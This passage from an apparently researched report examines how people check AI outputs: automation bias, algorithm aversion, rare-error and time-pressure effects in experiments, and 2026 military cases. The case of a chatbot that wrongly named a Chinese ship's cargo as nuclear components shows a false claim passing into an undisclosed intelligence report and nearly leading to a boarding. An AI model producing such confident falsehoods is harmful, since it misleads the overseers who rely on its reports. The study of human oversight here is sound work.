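Pearson and colleagues found the same with members of the public. They asked 295 people to judge whether each of 80 faces was real or computer-generated, with guidance that was wrong for half the faces. On average, participants followed the wrong guidance for 17.9 of 40 faces when it was labelled as coming from an AI and for 16.7 when it was labelled as coming from people, a difference that was not statistically significant.

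These experiments don't settle the question, because the advice had the same wording under both labels. A real colleague may hedge, and the doctor can ask how sure the colleague is. Doctors also usually ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, as Gaube and colleagues note, whereas software may show its answer first.

A decisive trial would have a model and a colleague each give the same wrong diagnosis in their own words, then randomly label each text as the model's or the colleague's. If the model's text did more harm under both labels, the wording would be the cause. If the AI label did more harm with both texts, the cause would be deference to machines. The trial would also need a group that received no advice. Qazi and colleagues had no such group, so some of their 14-point difference may reflect help the second group missed rather than harm from the errors.

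A model can spread an error more widely than a colleague can, because it may give the same wrong answer to everyone who uses it, while a doctor's mistaken belief affects the few people who ask that doctor.

### Trust built by correct outputs

Some growth in trust is reasonable. If an operator starts out treating every possible error rate as equally likely, and then sees n correct outputs in a row, the estimated chance that the next one is wrong is:

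> chance of an error = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

This gives an error probability of about 8% after ten correct outputs and 1% after 100. The estimate holds only if the next case is like the earlier ones. In the mammography experiment, radiologists who reasoned this way from the first ten images would have expected errors in about 8% of the rest, but the researchers had put errors in 30% of them. Vicente and Matute also kept errors out of the first ten images to preserve trust in the AI. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw errors from the start, so neither shows how much the run of correct outputs contributed to people accepting the later wrong ones.

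A much larger experiment tested this and found no meaningful effect. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each screen showed the figure, the table it came from and the rules for what counted as correct. The first three of ten figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how people judged the other seven. However, three outputs may be too few to build much trust, and a run of errors can lower trust only in people who notice them.

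Existing attitudes seemed to matter more. Among the about 1,200 participants who had answered questions about AI and automation a week earlier, the more sceptical accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct ones. However, four of the seven figures that counted towards accuracy were wrong, which gave an advantage to anyone who rejected figures readily. If only 5% had been wrong, the same scepticism could have lowered overall accuracy.

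In the study of faces, people with more favourable attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from generated ones. This link was significant among those with AI-labelled guidance but not among those with human-labelled guidance, which does not show that the two groups differed. Half of the guidance was also wrong, so distrust again harmed people's performance less than it would with an accurate system.

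### The effort of checking

Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to object. Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right one. Those who had to type accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones. They were slightly more accurate (68% against 66%), but this difference disappeared after statistical adjustment. The extra work therefore seems to have made people more reluctant to flag figures without making them worse at recognising errors.

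In many workplaces, objecting to an AI output takes more effort than accepting it. A doctor can accept an AI's "no bleeding" result and carry on, but questioning it means calling a radiologist and explaining why.

Offering a bonus of £0.75 to the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference. The sum may have been too small, or participants may already have been doing their best. They spent as long on wrong figures as on right ones, about 55 seconds.

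Participants missed some errors because they lacked the knowledge to spot them, so lack of effort can't explain all the misses. They caught 82% of figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the reporting rules, even though a summary of the rules was on the screen. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

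Checking also yields less as a model improves. On average, the number of checks needed to catch one error is:

> checks per error caught = 1 ÷ (prevalence × hit rate)

An operator who catches 60% of errors will find, on average, one in every 33 checks if 5% of outputs are wrong, and one in every 167 if 1% are wrong. If each check takes 46 seconds, the average for people who had the full article in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, finding one error takes about 26 minutes in the first case and over two hours in the second. An operator who stops checking will usually see nothing go wrong, and may conclude that the checks were unnecessary.

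### Rarity of errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues first showed this in visual search, using an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In several later experiments with untrained people, miss rates reached 40% or more when targets appeared in 10% of the images or fewer.

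People probably accept wrong AI outputs for several reasons. According to *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026), people who expect few targets need more evidence before they call something a target, and they stop searching sooner. Eye-tracking research reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* shows that they also look at fewer objects in each image. They have fewer hits and fewer false alarms, as expected if they need more evidence to report a target. Habit is another reason. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who repeatedly answer "absent" can start to do so too quickly.

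Professionals are also susceptible to the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies that found it in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers looking for hazards. The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one change increased the detection of rare targets, and it also raised false alarms. This was adding bursts of trials in which targets were common and people got feedback. Since slower responses did not help, haste cannot be the only cause.

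Applying these findings to AI errors requires an inference, because the participants were searching for objects rather than judging a machine's claims. For an operator with an AI aid, both the condition and the AI's mistakes are also rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that screening finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women in North America. If an AI missed a tenth of them, a radiologist would see a cancer the AI had missed only about once in 3,000 examinations.

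Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied the rarity of cancer together with AI support. They assembled a set of Swedish mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, and had radiologists read them first without a commercial AI and then, six weeks later, with it. To test the effect of rare AI errors, a study would keep the cases the same and vary how often the AI is wrong. Skitka's flight simulation came close because its aid seldom failed, but it used only one error rate, so it can't show whether rarer failures would have been harder to notice.

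### Why a better model leaves harder errors

A more accurate model makes fewer errors, and the mix of errors also changes because developers tend to remove obvious errors first, as these are the easiest to find and fix. The table shows how this could affect an operator whose checking does not change. It uses the catch rates from the emissions experiment and invented error counts for an older and a newer model, each producing 1,000 outputs.

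| Type of error | Share caught | Older model: errors | Older model: caught | Newer model: errors | Newer model: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% | 50 | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong year or category | 77% | 30 | 23 | 10 | 8 |
| Breaks the reporting rules | 31% | 20 | 6 | 20 | 6 |
| All | 70% for the older model, 46% for the newer | 100 | 70 | 30 | 14 |

The operator's overall hit rate falls from 70% to 46%, even though the operator is just as good at catching each type. The prevalence effect would probably lower it further. The newer model is still safer in this example, because 16 errors get through instead of 30. It makes 70% fewer errors, but only about 46% fewer get through. If the operator stopped catching errors altogether, 30 would get through, as many as got through with the older model.

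The remaining errors may also fall on cases that people find hard. In the 2021 X-ray study, wrong advice was especially harmful on images with abnormalities behind the heart or at the top of a lung, where doctors often overlook disease. If a model's remaining errors cluster in such places, a human check adds little protection.

### Rejecting correct advice

Operators can also fail by rejecting correct outputs, a problem known as algorithm aversion. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, warns of both algorithm aversion and automation bias. Beck and colleagues cite research showing that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it still outperforms humans.

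Rejecting correct AI advice can do more damage than accepting wrong advice. In the data pooled by Berger and colleagues, people kept a wrong first answer despite correct AI advice about five times as often as they gave up a right answer for a wrong one. This seems to contradict the mammography experiment, where wrong suggestions had a very large effect. The timing of the advice may explain much of the difference. Berger and colleagues counted people who had already given their own answer, and people tend to give their own opinion more weight than advice. The radiologists saw the AI's suggestion before they had committed to an answer.

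Under-reliance may also explain why doctors gained so little from GPT-4 in the trial described earlier, even though the model did much better alone (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*). The researchers suggested that doctors wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but the trial did not test any of these explanations.

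The same people can accept wrong AI outputs and reject correct ones. Pearson and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people matched faces with help from a simulated recognition system. The participants did worse than the system alone because they overruled it when it was right and failed to overrule it when it was wrong.

In an experiment by Pearson and colleagues, participants followed correct guidance for 30.3 of 40 faces on average and wrong guidance for 17.3 of 40. They interpret this as strategic use of the guidance, but people can often judge a face correctly without help, so their answers would match correct guidance more often even if they never read it. In the earlier study they used as a baseline, unaided people were right 67% of the time. At that rate, someone who ignored the guidance would agree with it for about 26.8 of the 40 faces when it was correct and 13.2 when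 it was wrong. The guidance therefore seems to have corrected about 3.5 answers and introduced about 4.1 errors, which fits the overall accuracy of 66%, no better than the baseline.

The more accurate a system is, the more likely an operator is to be wrong when rejecting its outputs. If it is right 99% of the time, an operator who rejects 10% of its correct outputs wrongly rejects 99 in every 1,000 outputs, while one who accepts every wrong output accepts only ten. The harm from those 99 rejections depends on what the operator does next. An operator who looks at more evidence and then accepts the output loses time, but if they replace it with their own wrong answer, a patient may miss treatment that the AI had correctly recommended.

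## What time pressure does to checking

Time pressure on an operator can come from a deadline for one decision, a queue of outputs, or stress and other tasks that take up attention. A doctor treating a stroke has a deadline, since brain tissue dies while she studies the scan. A radiologist with 80 scans to read by evening has a queue. Even if none of the scans is urgent, an extra minute on one leaves a minute less for the rest. A soldier who reads an AI summary while talking on the radio may have time to check it but too little attention, like the students in Skitka's flight simulation who had to work a joystick while they watched the gauges.

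Checks can be very short in practice. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, cite target times of 40 to 70 seconds per traveller at passport control, and the military target reviews discussed in the next section reportedly took about 20 seconds.

Most experiments create time pressure with a countdown on each item, which most closely resembles a deadline. The results apply only partly to a queue, because someone working through a queue can spend longer on a suspicious output and make up the time on other items. Countdowns also reproduce only some of the effects of stress. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier research in which stress narrowed people's attention, reduced their working memory and led them to use less of the available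 information.

### How a deadline changes one check

Psychologists often describe a decision as evidence accumulation, in which a person gathers evidence bit by bit until the balance between two answers reaches a threshold. For an operator checking an AI's output, the two answers are "this output is correct" and "this output is wrong". A deadline lowers the threshold, so the operator decides on weaker evidence. Seeing the AI's answer first moves the starting balance towards "correct", so the operator needs less evidence to accept the output than to flag it.

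A simple version of this model gives exact rates. It measures the balance as the natural logarithm of the odds that the output is wrong, and assumes that evidence arrives in small steps and that the operator weighs each step correctly. The operator flags the output when the balance reaches a and accepts it at −a. The AI's answer gives "correct" a head start of s, so the balance begins at −s. Then:

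> hit rate = (e^a − e^s) ÷ (e^a − e^(−a))
>
> false-alarm rate = (e^(−s) − e^(−a)) ÷ (e^a − e^(−a))

An operator with a threshold of 3 stops checking at odds of about 20 to 1, and one with a threshold of 1.5 stops at about 4.5 to 1. An operator with a head start of 1 initially treats the output as 2.7 times as likely to be right as wrong.

| Threshold (a) | Head start (s) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
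|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 95% | 5% |
| 3 | 1 | 87% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 82% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 41% | 3% |

In this example, the lower threshold alone lowers the hit rate by 13 percentage points and the head start alone lowers it by about 9, but together they lower it by 54. An operator with plenty of time can overcome a head start by gathering more evidence, but a hurried operator stops before the evidence has outweighed it. The hurried operator also raises few false alarms, so colleagues may see someone who works fast and rarely objects.

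A head start is reasonable if the system is usually right, and it becomes a bias only when it is larger than the system's record justifies. The model also assumes that every moment of looking is equally informative. In practice, the only fact that exposes an error may be in a document that takes a minute to open, and a check shorter than that will miss it.

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) starts from an older account of anchoring that leads to a similar prediction. In this account, people begin at the anchor, adjust away from it and stop at the first answer that seems plausible. Adjusting takes time, so it can be sensible to stop early and trade accuracy for speed.

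To test whether more time would help people catch an AI's errors, researchers asked 47 online workers to predict whether students had passed a class, using ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures. After 15 practice questions, participants answered 36 more with an AI's prediction on the screen. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each question and could not move on early. On eight questions, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction. Participants rejected 48% of these errors when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

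The extra time seems to have made people better at recognising errors, rather than just more suspicious. On the other 28 questions, they disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time however long they had. Treating that 10% as the false-alarm rate gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.2 at 10 seconds and 1.7 at 25. These values are approximate because the AI was also wrong on seven of those 28 questions. The size of the effect is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the trend of about 2 to 27 percentage points over the 15 extra seconds.

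More time did not stop people from anchoring on the AI's answer. In a second experiment with 479 people, Rastogi and colleagues looked at questions on which the AI was wrong and had low confidence. People who never saw the AI's answer got 61.8% of these right in 25 seconds, while a group that saw it got 37.5% right in the same time. Another group, which was also told that the AI's confidence was low, got only 43.8% right.

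### What a queue does

Suppose four reviewers face 120 AI outputs an hour. Together they have 240 minutes, or two minutes per output. If a full check takes six minutes, they can fully check 40 outputs, a third of the total. Suppose also that six of the 120 outputs are wrong. The number of errors they catch is:

> errors caught = number of errors × share of outputs checked × hit rate

The table compares two ways of using the time. The hit rates are assumptions chosen for illustration, not measurements.

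| Policy | Outputs checked per hour | Assumed hit rate | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full check of a random third | 40 | 90% | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Two-minute check of everything | 120 | 50% | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The short checks catch more errors in total, although each one is much less likely to catch an error. They remain the better choice as long as their hit rate is above 30%. Under the evidence accumulation model, they can often stay above that rate, because most of a check's hit rate comes from its early part. In the example above without a head start, halving the threshold shortens the average check by about 65% but lowers the hit rate only from 95% to 82%. But if the contradicting evidence takes three minutes to find, a two-minute check catches almost nothing, and full checks are the better choice.

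False alarms also reduce the advantage of short checks. Suppose the short checks wrongly flag 10% of correct outputs and every flag leads to a six-minute full check. Each output then takes an average of 2.7 minutes instead of two, so the reviewers check about 88 an hour and catch about 2.2 errors. If the false-alarm rate is 20%, they check about 73 and catch 1.8, the same as with full checks of a random third. Selecting outputs to check by some method other than random choice could also change the comparison, as the section on remedies discusses.

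A queue also makes the delay from careful checking more visible than the errors it catches. If the reviewers spend an extra half-minute on each output, or two and a half minutes in total, they finish 96 an hour and the backlog grows by 24. After eight hours, 192 outputs are waiting, which is two more hours of work.

The experiments by Swaroop and colleagues come closest to this situation, because participants had to complete as many cases as they could. They prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens by applying rules on the screen. An AI recommended the best medicine for 60% of the aliens, an acceptable but inferior one for 20% and a wrong one for 20%. In the main experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes. Half saw a timer for the session and another that counted down from a recommended 60 seconds per alien, although they could keep working after the countdown ended. The other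 half saw no timers.

| | No timers | Timers |
|---|---|---|
| **AI's answer shown at the start** | | |
| Average time per alien | 76 seconds | 41 seconds |
| Accuracy score | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Inferior or wrong advice followed | 41% | 59% |
| **AI's answer shown after the person's own** | | |
| Average time per alien | 79 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accuracy score | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Inferior or wrong advice followed | 36% | 44% |

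The timers had a large effect even though both groups had the same 20 minutes. When the AI's answer came first, people with timers worked almost twice as fast and their accuracy hardly fell. But at these rates, a person without timers treats about 16 aliens in 20 minutes and follows poor advice for about 2.6 of them, while a person with timers treats about 29 and follows it for about 6.9. A manager who looked only at speed and accuracy would miss this increase and want to install the timers.

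The accuracy score fell so little partly because following the AI saves time when it is right, and partly because an inferior medicine still earned half a point. People who worked without any AI couldn't save time this way, and their score fell from 0.66 to 0.51 when they saw the timers.

In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people alternate between five-minute blocks with and without timers. When the AI's answer came first, people followed poor advice 51% of the time without timers and 56% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. People who had worked with timers kept working at the faster pace after the timers were gone. This may have hidden an effect of time pressure, and it suggests that careful checking does not return as soon as the pressure eases.

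### The pathology experiment

The most detailed study of time pressure on medical experts is Rosbach and colleagues' experiment on estimating tumour cells, discussed earlier to introduce negative consultations. The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other member of pathology staff, and more than half had over 15 years of experience. Each judged the same 20 images alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI. The AI was a real detector that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

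In both sessions of the study reported in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers first calculated that a person would need about seven seconds to look, think and type a number. People in a pilot test found that too short, so the researchers instead used the average time of the fastest pilot participant. The image blurred after three-quarters of the countdown, but the software still accepted late answers. Experts therefore saw each of these images clearly for about seven and a half seconds, then could take as long as they liked to decide.

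An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that a common form of DNA sequencing requires. The experts made 560 estimates with the AI's help. In 67 of these, they switched to the AI's side of the 25% line. The switch corrected an error 29 times and created one 38 times. Those 38 negative consultations are the 7% that the study reports.

| | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
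|---|---|---|
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Average error, all estimates with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Average error, all estimates without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Time pressure did not make negative consultations more frequent, but the errors in them were larger and experts relied more on the AI overall. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report of the same experiment, found that reliance within negative consultations also rose, from 0.58 to 0.65. The AI helped on average, and the average error was smaller with both the AI and a time limit than with neither.

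With only 19 cases in each condition, the study cannot firmly establish that the frequency stayed steady or that the errors grew larger under time pressure. If the 280 judgements in each condition were independent, the data would be compatible with a rise or fall of about four percentage points, so pressure could have raised the rate from 7% to 11% undetected. On the same assumption, the 8.4-point difference in error size is only about 1.3 times its standard error. Rosbach and colleagues treat these comparisons as descriptive for a similar reason. The evidence for a rise in overall reliance is stronger, because it includes nearly all the estimates and the rise was statistically significant.

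The 7% is also a share of all 560 assisted estimates, not just those where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong. If there were 150 of those, for example, the experts gave up a correct judgement in 25% of them.

Experts may also change their estimates between two sessions for reasons unrelated to the AI. Suppose an image contains 30% tumour cells, the AI says 20%, and an expert who ignores the AI gives estimates that vary around 30% with a standard deviation of ten points. The first estimate will be above 25% about 69% of the time, and the second will be below it about 31% of the time. The study would then record a negative consultation in 21% of such cases, although the AI had no influence. Random changes would also create some of the 29 apparent corrections. The experiment had no comparison group that made both sets of estimates without the AI, which would have shown how many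 changes happen anyway.

The same problem affects the reliance score, a version of the weight of advice that always stays between 0 and 1:

> reliance = distance moved ÷ (distance moved + distance still left to the AI's estimate)

This formula doesn't account for whether people move toward the AI's estimate or away from it. An expert who first estimates 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and then changes to 30% has moved away from the AI, but still scores 10 ÷ (10 + 30), or 0.25. If a time limit makes people's estimates less consistent, it can therefore raise the score without making them rely more on the AI.

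Rosbach and colleagues also used a statistical model that does take direction into account. Under time pressure, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight on the expert's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This supports a real rise in reliance on the AI, but the weights would also shift this way if the first estimates became less consistent, because a noisy estimate predicts the final one less well. Here too, a group without the AI in either session would help to distinguish the two explanations.

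*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* analyses the same 28 people and the same estimates, so it is not independent evidence. It examines confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that agrees with one's beliefs. When the AI's estimate was within 15 points of an expert's own wrong estimate, and wrong in the same direction, experts gave the AI a weight of 0.60 in their final answer. When the two estimates were further apart, the weight was 0.43. Experts were also more confident when the AI agreed with their mistake (3.87 on a five-point scale, against 3.24).

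The researchers expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias and concluded that it had weakened it. Without a limit, each extra ten points between the AI's estimate and the expert's first one left the final answer 6.5 points further from the AI. With the limit, the figure was 5.6 points. But suppose experts simply gave the AI a fixed weight, whether or not it agreed with them:

> final gap to the AI = (1 − weight on the AI) × first gap to the AI

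A fall from 0.65 to 0.56 would then mean only that the weight had risen from 0.35 to 0.44, which is the same increase in reliance. The researchers recognised that fixed weights could produce such a pattern, and compared the weights for near and distant advice to rule this out. They did not make that comparison separately with and without the time limit, so how pressure affects confirmation bias remains an open question.

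### Why the experiments disagree

Other experiments have given mixed results. Rosbach and colleagues cite Rice, Hughes and colleagues (2008), *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure*, as evidence that people depend more on automation when time is short. They cite Rieger and Manzey (2020), *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, as evidence that people depend on it less. But that paper mainly reports accuracy, which can fall either because people ignore good advice or because they follow bad advice.

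Rieger and Manzey had people search X-rays of luggage for 4.5 or 9 seconds, with or without an automated aid. In one experiment, the aid gave its advice before people inspected the image, and less time made people less accurate whether or not they had the aid. In the other, the aid gave its advice afterwards, and less time reduced accuracy only for people without the aid. In both experiments, people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

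Hua and colleagues also showed the AI's answer last, but found that reliance rose under time pressure. Their 129 participants saw pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and said whether both photographs showed the same person. They then saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and gave a final answer. The system improved people's accuracy most when they had seen the faces for the shortest time. When the system was wrong, it made them less accurate at every viewing time.

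The table sets these results beside those described above.

| Task | Time per item | When the AI's answer appeared | Effect of less time or visible timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating tumour cells | 10-second countdown or no limit | With the image | Reliance rose, negative consultations did not |
| Predicting student results | 10 to 25 seconds | With the question | People rejected fewer planted errors |
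| Treating aliens | 60-second timer or no timer | With the question | People followed much more poor advice |
| Treating aliens | 60-second timer or no timer | After the person's answer | People followed slightly more poor advice |
| Searching luggage | 4.5 or 9 seconds | Before inspection | Accuracy fell with and without the aid |
| Searching luggage | 4.5 or 9 seconds | After inspection | Accuracy fell only without the aid |
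| Matching faces | 2, 5 or 10 seconds | After the person's answer | Reliance rose |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from when the AI's answer appears. If people see it before forming their own answer, they may not move away from it when hurried. If they see it afterward, the effect depends on whether the time limit shortens their first answer or their reconsideration. Swaroop and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Cao and others that varied the two separately. Less time for the first answer did not consistently change reliance on the AI, but less time to reconsider usually reduced it, presumably because people kept the answer they already had. A time limit can therefore protect an operator from a wrong output or stop the operator from accepting a right one, depending on which stage it shortens.

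In the face experiment, the short time limit applied to viewing the photographs, not to making the final decision. The photographs had already disappeared when the system's answer came up, so participants could only compare the answer with their memory of a face they had seen for as little as two seconds. The experiment therefore shows how far people defer to a system when they can no longer verify its answer, but not how well they verify in a hurry.

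The difficulty of the check also matters. Time should matter most when the evidence that exposes an error can be found, but only with some effort. Hua and colleagues first ran their experiment with an easier set of faces and found no statistically significant effect. They suggest that people did too well alone for the system to help much. At the other extreme, a check may be so hard that extra seconds make no difference. Counting every cell in a tissue image takes far longer than anyone in the pathology experiment was likely to spend, so experts estimated by eye with or without the countdown. This may be one reason the countdown did not make negative consultations more frequent.

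When people are short of time, they may stop looking for that evidence. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, made participants uncover each X-ray bit by bit with a mouse, which recorded how much of it they examined. With 5 seconds instead of 10, they uncovered less of the images that contained no dangerous items. They also missed more dangerous items, even with an aid that was right 85% of the time. People can examine less of an image without deciding to trust the aid more, so a lower hit rate does not always mean that trust has grown.

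People may also use automation more under pressure without changing how they work. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had people plan missile strikes with software that could match missiles to missions. When time became short, participants used the software more often, but the researchers found no significant change in their strategies. How often people used the software does not show how many of its answers they checked.

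The quality of the aid determines whether greater reliance does harm. In experiments with a simulated drone, people who had to find targets quickly relied more on an automated detector. The added reliance improved overall performance when the detector was highly reliable and worsened it when the detector was not. In later work, the benefit appeared only when the targets were hard to find.

Such results make sense if people are weighing their own accuracy against the system's. Suppose that an operator and a system disagree on a yes-or-no question, and that their mistakes are independent. The odds that the system is right are:

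> odds for the system = [system's accuracy ÷ system's error rate] ÷ [operator's accuracy ÷ operator's error rate]

If a system is right 92.3% of the time (odds of 12 to 1) and an operator is right 75% of the time (3 to 1), the odds favor the system by 4 to 1 when they disagree, so the operator should usually give way. If haste lowers the operator's accuracy to 60%, the odds rise to 8 to 1. With a system that is right 70% of the time, the operator should keep their own answer at 75% accuracy but give way at 60%. Relying more on the system under pressure can therefore be a sound response to one's own declining accuracy.

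An operator who is short of time can reasonably rely on an AI system only if they know how accurate it is on the cases at hand. Rastogi and colleagues told participants that the AI was 85% accurate. That was true of the practice questions, but only 58% of the predictions shown afterward were right, and participants in a hurry had little chance to discover the difference. An operator would be in the same position if a system that performed well in testing began to receive unfamiliar images.

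An operator who defers to the system no longer catches its errors, even when there is good reason to defer. In the face experiment, the system was wrong on two of the 26 pairs at each viewing time. Someone who always accepted its answer would have been right 92.3% of the time, better than the average participant did with its help, but would have caught neither error. In one of the two errors, the system judged two different people to be the same person, the kind of mistake that lets someone through passport control on another person's passport.

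## Cases in military intelligence and targeting

The public usually doesn't know which AI outputs were wrong in a military case or how long people had to check them, whereas researchers know both in an experiment. Most of the public information about the three cases below comes from anonymous officials quoted in the press, and the armed forces involved have disputed much of it or declined to comment. The cases can show where people missed an error, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

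### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Its answer, which combined open sources with classified signals intelligence, was that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Lillis and Cohen broke the story for CNN on 18 September, and *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises it in detail.

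The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the boarding, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and not all of them confirmed every detail. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes an extract from the story that attributes the armed boarding party and the aircraft already in the air each to two sources. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". According to Schuler, CNN asked the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific for comment and got no reply. Many outlets have since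 retold the story, but they all rely on CNN and add no independent evidence.

CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN could not determine where it was going either. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the chatbot invented the components, as language models sometimes do when they lack a fact, or misread something real, such as an industrial part with both civilian and military uses. It is also unclear which model the analyst used and how long they had to check its answer.

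Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias, but the public facts don't establish whether it was. The analyst may have had the manifest on the screen and followed the chatbot anyway, which would be automation bias. Alternatively, the analyst may have checked the evidence and misread it, or had no evidence that contradicted the claim. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who don't question where their data came from, but that AI makes it much easier for them to be confident while seeing less of the underlying sources.

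The second use of AI probably made the error harder to catch, because the report's familiar format apparently made the analysis look like any other intelligence product. The Pentagon's principles require military AI to be traceable. Yet officials learned that AI had helped to write this report only when they investigated it, which suggests that the report did not disclose this. Schuler adds that different parts of the military use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

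Officials stopped the operation by comparing the claim with intelligence that did not come from the chatbot. CNN's account does not make clear why they rechecked it. If they did so because of the prospect of boarding a Chinese ship, the same safeguard would not catch the opposite error. Had the chatbot wrongly cleared a ship carrying weapons components, nobody would have launched aircraft or had a reason to reopen the file. Incidents that become public are therefore likely to be false alarms, even if missed threats are just as common. CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive.

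Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate both this incident and the strike on Minab described below. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes their letter, which refers to a "potential AI-hallucination". Warner and Reed are the senior Democrats on the Senate's intelligence and armed services committees, but the letter cites public reports, so it does not independently confirm CNN's account. The senators also wrote that standards should ensure that no intelligence product in circulation contains AI-generated errors. No test could show that a unit meets that standard, because a unit that catches every seeded error could still miss others.

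### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school for girls in Minab, in southern Iran. 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the war. In a July letter to the Defense Secretary and the head of US Central Command, 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cited reports of about 120 dead children and at least 175 deaths in all. The most recent figures come from a Bloomberg investigation in September. Erfan's (2026) summary of it, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, gives at least 123 children among more than 150 dead, with totals of up to 175 in other reports.

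The reports agree that the basic error was in US targeting records, which still listed the building as a naval facility. It had once belonged to an adjacent Iranian military base. According to a New York Times account of the Pentagon's preliminary findings, cited in Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, a fence separating the school from the base went up some time between 2013 and 2016.

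In 2019, an analyst noted that the site seemed to have become a school, but recorded this in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the database the military uses to develop targets. Others reviewed the site several times in later years without updating that database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, adds that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the main one. The main database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing problems in 2020.

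The imagery was seven years old, according to a New York Times report that The Decoder cites. That would date it to about 2019, at least three years after the fence went up. If both reports are right, even the old pictures should have shown the fence, so their age is only part of the explanation. Reviewers may have looked at a picture of a fenced-off school and seen a naval building because the record listed it as one, much as a doctor who has read "3%" may dismiss a faint white patch.

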